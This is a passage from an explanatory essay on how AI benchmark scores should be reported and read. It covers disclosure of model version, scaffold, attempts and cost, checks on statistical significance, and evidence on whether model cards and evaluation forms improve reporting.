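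Running 100 altered tasks would cost $178 in tokens, but writing and checking them would cost $30,000, at $300 a task. An evaluator with a small budget should usually leave that entry as "unknown" and spend any spare money on repeated attempts, especially if buyers will use the model without supervision.

Few people will read the whole table, so the evaluator also needs a version short enough for an announcement:

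> Model M (3 November version, high effort) solved 82% of benchmark X's 500 tasks (95% interval: 79% to 85%) in one attempt each, at $1.78 a task. We can't rule out contamination. The developer supplied the tokens.

### Reading a score without these details

Most readers will see only "82% on benchmark X", perhaps beside a rival's 78%. They can save time by starting with the questions most likely to make the score irrelevant:

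1. **Did the evaluator test the product on offer?** The score should be for the same version, reasoning effort and scaffold that the customer will get. Meta's Llama 4 score on Chatbot Arena failed this test.
2. **How many attempts and how much money did it take?** If the announcement doesn't say, the reader shouldn't assume one attempt at an ordinary price.
3. **Who reported the score, and has anyone else got a similar one?** A second result from an independent evaluator is worth more than a longer description from the developer.
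4. **Is the lead larger than chance?** The reader needs only the two scores and the number of tasks for a rough answer.
5. **Are the tasks sound, and could the model know the answers?** Someone may already have published an audit of a popular benchmark.
6. **Is the score still current?** The model, the benchmark or the rival may have changed since the test.

In this example, the 4-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors if the reader treats the scores as separate samples of 500 tasks, which isn't enough to rule out chance. A difference in scaffolds could also explain the lead. A buyer who can't find out which scaffolds the two companies used should treat the models as tied.

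The buyer could then run both models on 100 tasks from their own work. At $1.78 an attempt, this would cost $356. If the models get different results on 20% of the tasks, the test would reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more. But the buyer would be testing the models on the right tasks with the right scaffold, and would learn what each model costs in practice.

A score can be accurate even if the report leaves out a detail. For a buyer who only wants to know whether a model can write simple programs, 82% on a hard coding benchmark is enough evidence, even without a confidence interval. The details matter much more when the buyer is choosing between models with similar scores or when a mistake would be expensive.

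### Whether disclosure is worth the trouble

Forms are easy to fill in badly. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 498 had a model card, a document describing the model. Only 75% of the models had fields specifically about safety, and many cards gave general warnings without saying how anyone had tested the model. More popular models didn't have fuller documentation. The study measured fullness mostly by counting safety-related words, which is a crude method, but it does show that the content of model cards can vary widely even when almost every model has one.

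The people who design these forms know the risk, which Dhar and colleagues call "compliance washing". Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good evaluation. Angulo and colleagues write that a form that had become a ritual would be worse than no form. Their software flags a claim of "controlled" without evidence beside it, but it can't detect false statements. A reader should therefore give more weight to entries that someone else could check, such as a version number or a set of task results, than to general assurances.

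Accepting "unknown" as an answer also makes careless form-filling less likely. An evaluator who must answer yes or no about training data they have never seen may guess. But an evaluator could also write "unknown" everywhere to avoid work, so the reason given for it matters. "Nobody outside the developer could check" is a fair reason for questions about training data, but not for questions about the evaluator's own transcripts.

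There is little evidence that better reporting changes what developers or buyers do. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people from their own networks. Most liked the system, and one said it saved a great deal of time. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that readers made better decisions. Angulo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether evaluators can complete their form correctly or whether readers understand it. OpenAI and Anthropic still announce coding scores that they warn about in their own footnotes. Someone could test the effect on buyers fairly cheaply by giving half of a group only the scores and the other half full statements, then comparing which models they choose.

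A developer may have good reason to protect its training data or an internal scaffold as a trade secret, but it has much less reason to withhold the number of attempts, the token limit or the date. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI's 2026 guide to third-party evaluations requires outside evaluators to disclose the system tested, the tools and harness, and the methods used to get the best performance. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the same kinds of detail about its own tests are too sensitive to publish. If the scaffold is secret, the developer can also report a score from a public scaffold, though this requires a new run.

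Filling in a form burdens small teams when it requires new analysis, but takes little work when the form only records what the harness has already logged. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that automatically convert the logs of three common harnesses, and their format accepts incomplete records. Lack of staff also can't be the main reason for today's gaps in reporting. In the Evaluation Cards study, developers recorded fewer settings than outside evaluators did for the same models and benchmarks, although companies that train large models usually have more money.

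Publishing every question and answer would ruin a hidden test set, and transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities could help criminals. The evaluator can instead publish an ID number for each task, along with whether the model passed and how many tokens it used. These records reveal nothing about the questions, but they let other people make a paired comparison with another model or recalculate the score after an audit removes some tasks.

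When the tasks are already public, publishing the models' answers as well can expose mistakes that an average score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project and compared the results with the official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. Pythia produced answers in the new run, although its scores were still low. On another benchmark, the two runs used different questions despite following the same instructions, because a software change had reordered the data.

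Shared results also save money. In the example above, if the first evaluator has published the results for each task, another evaluator who wants to compare a new model with Model M would pay for only one run. If the new model costs about the same to run, the comparison costs $890 instead of $1,780. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agents, repeated attempts and human graders.
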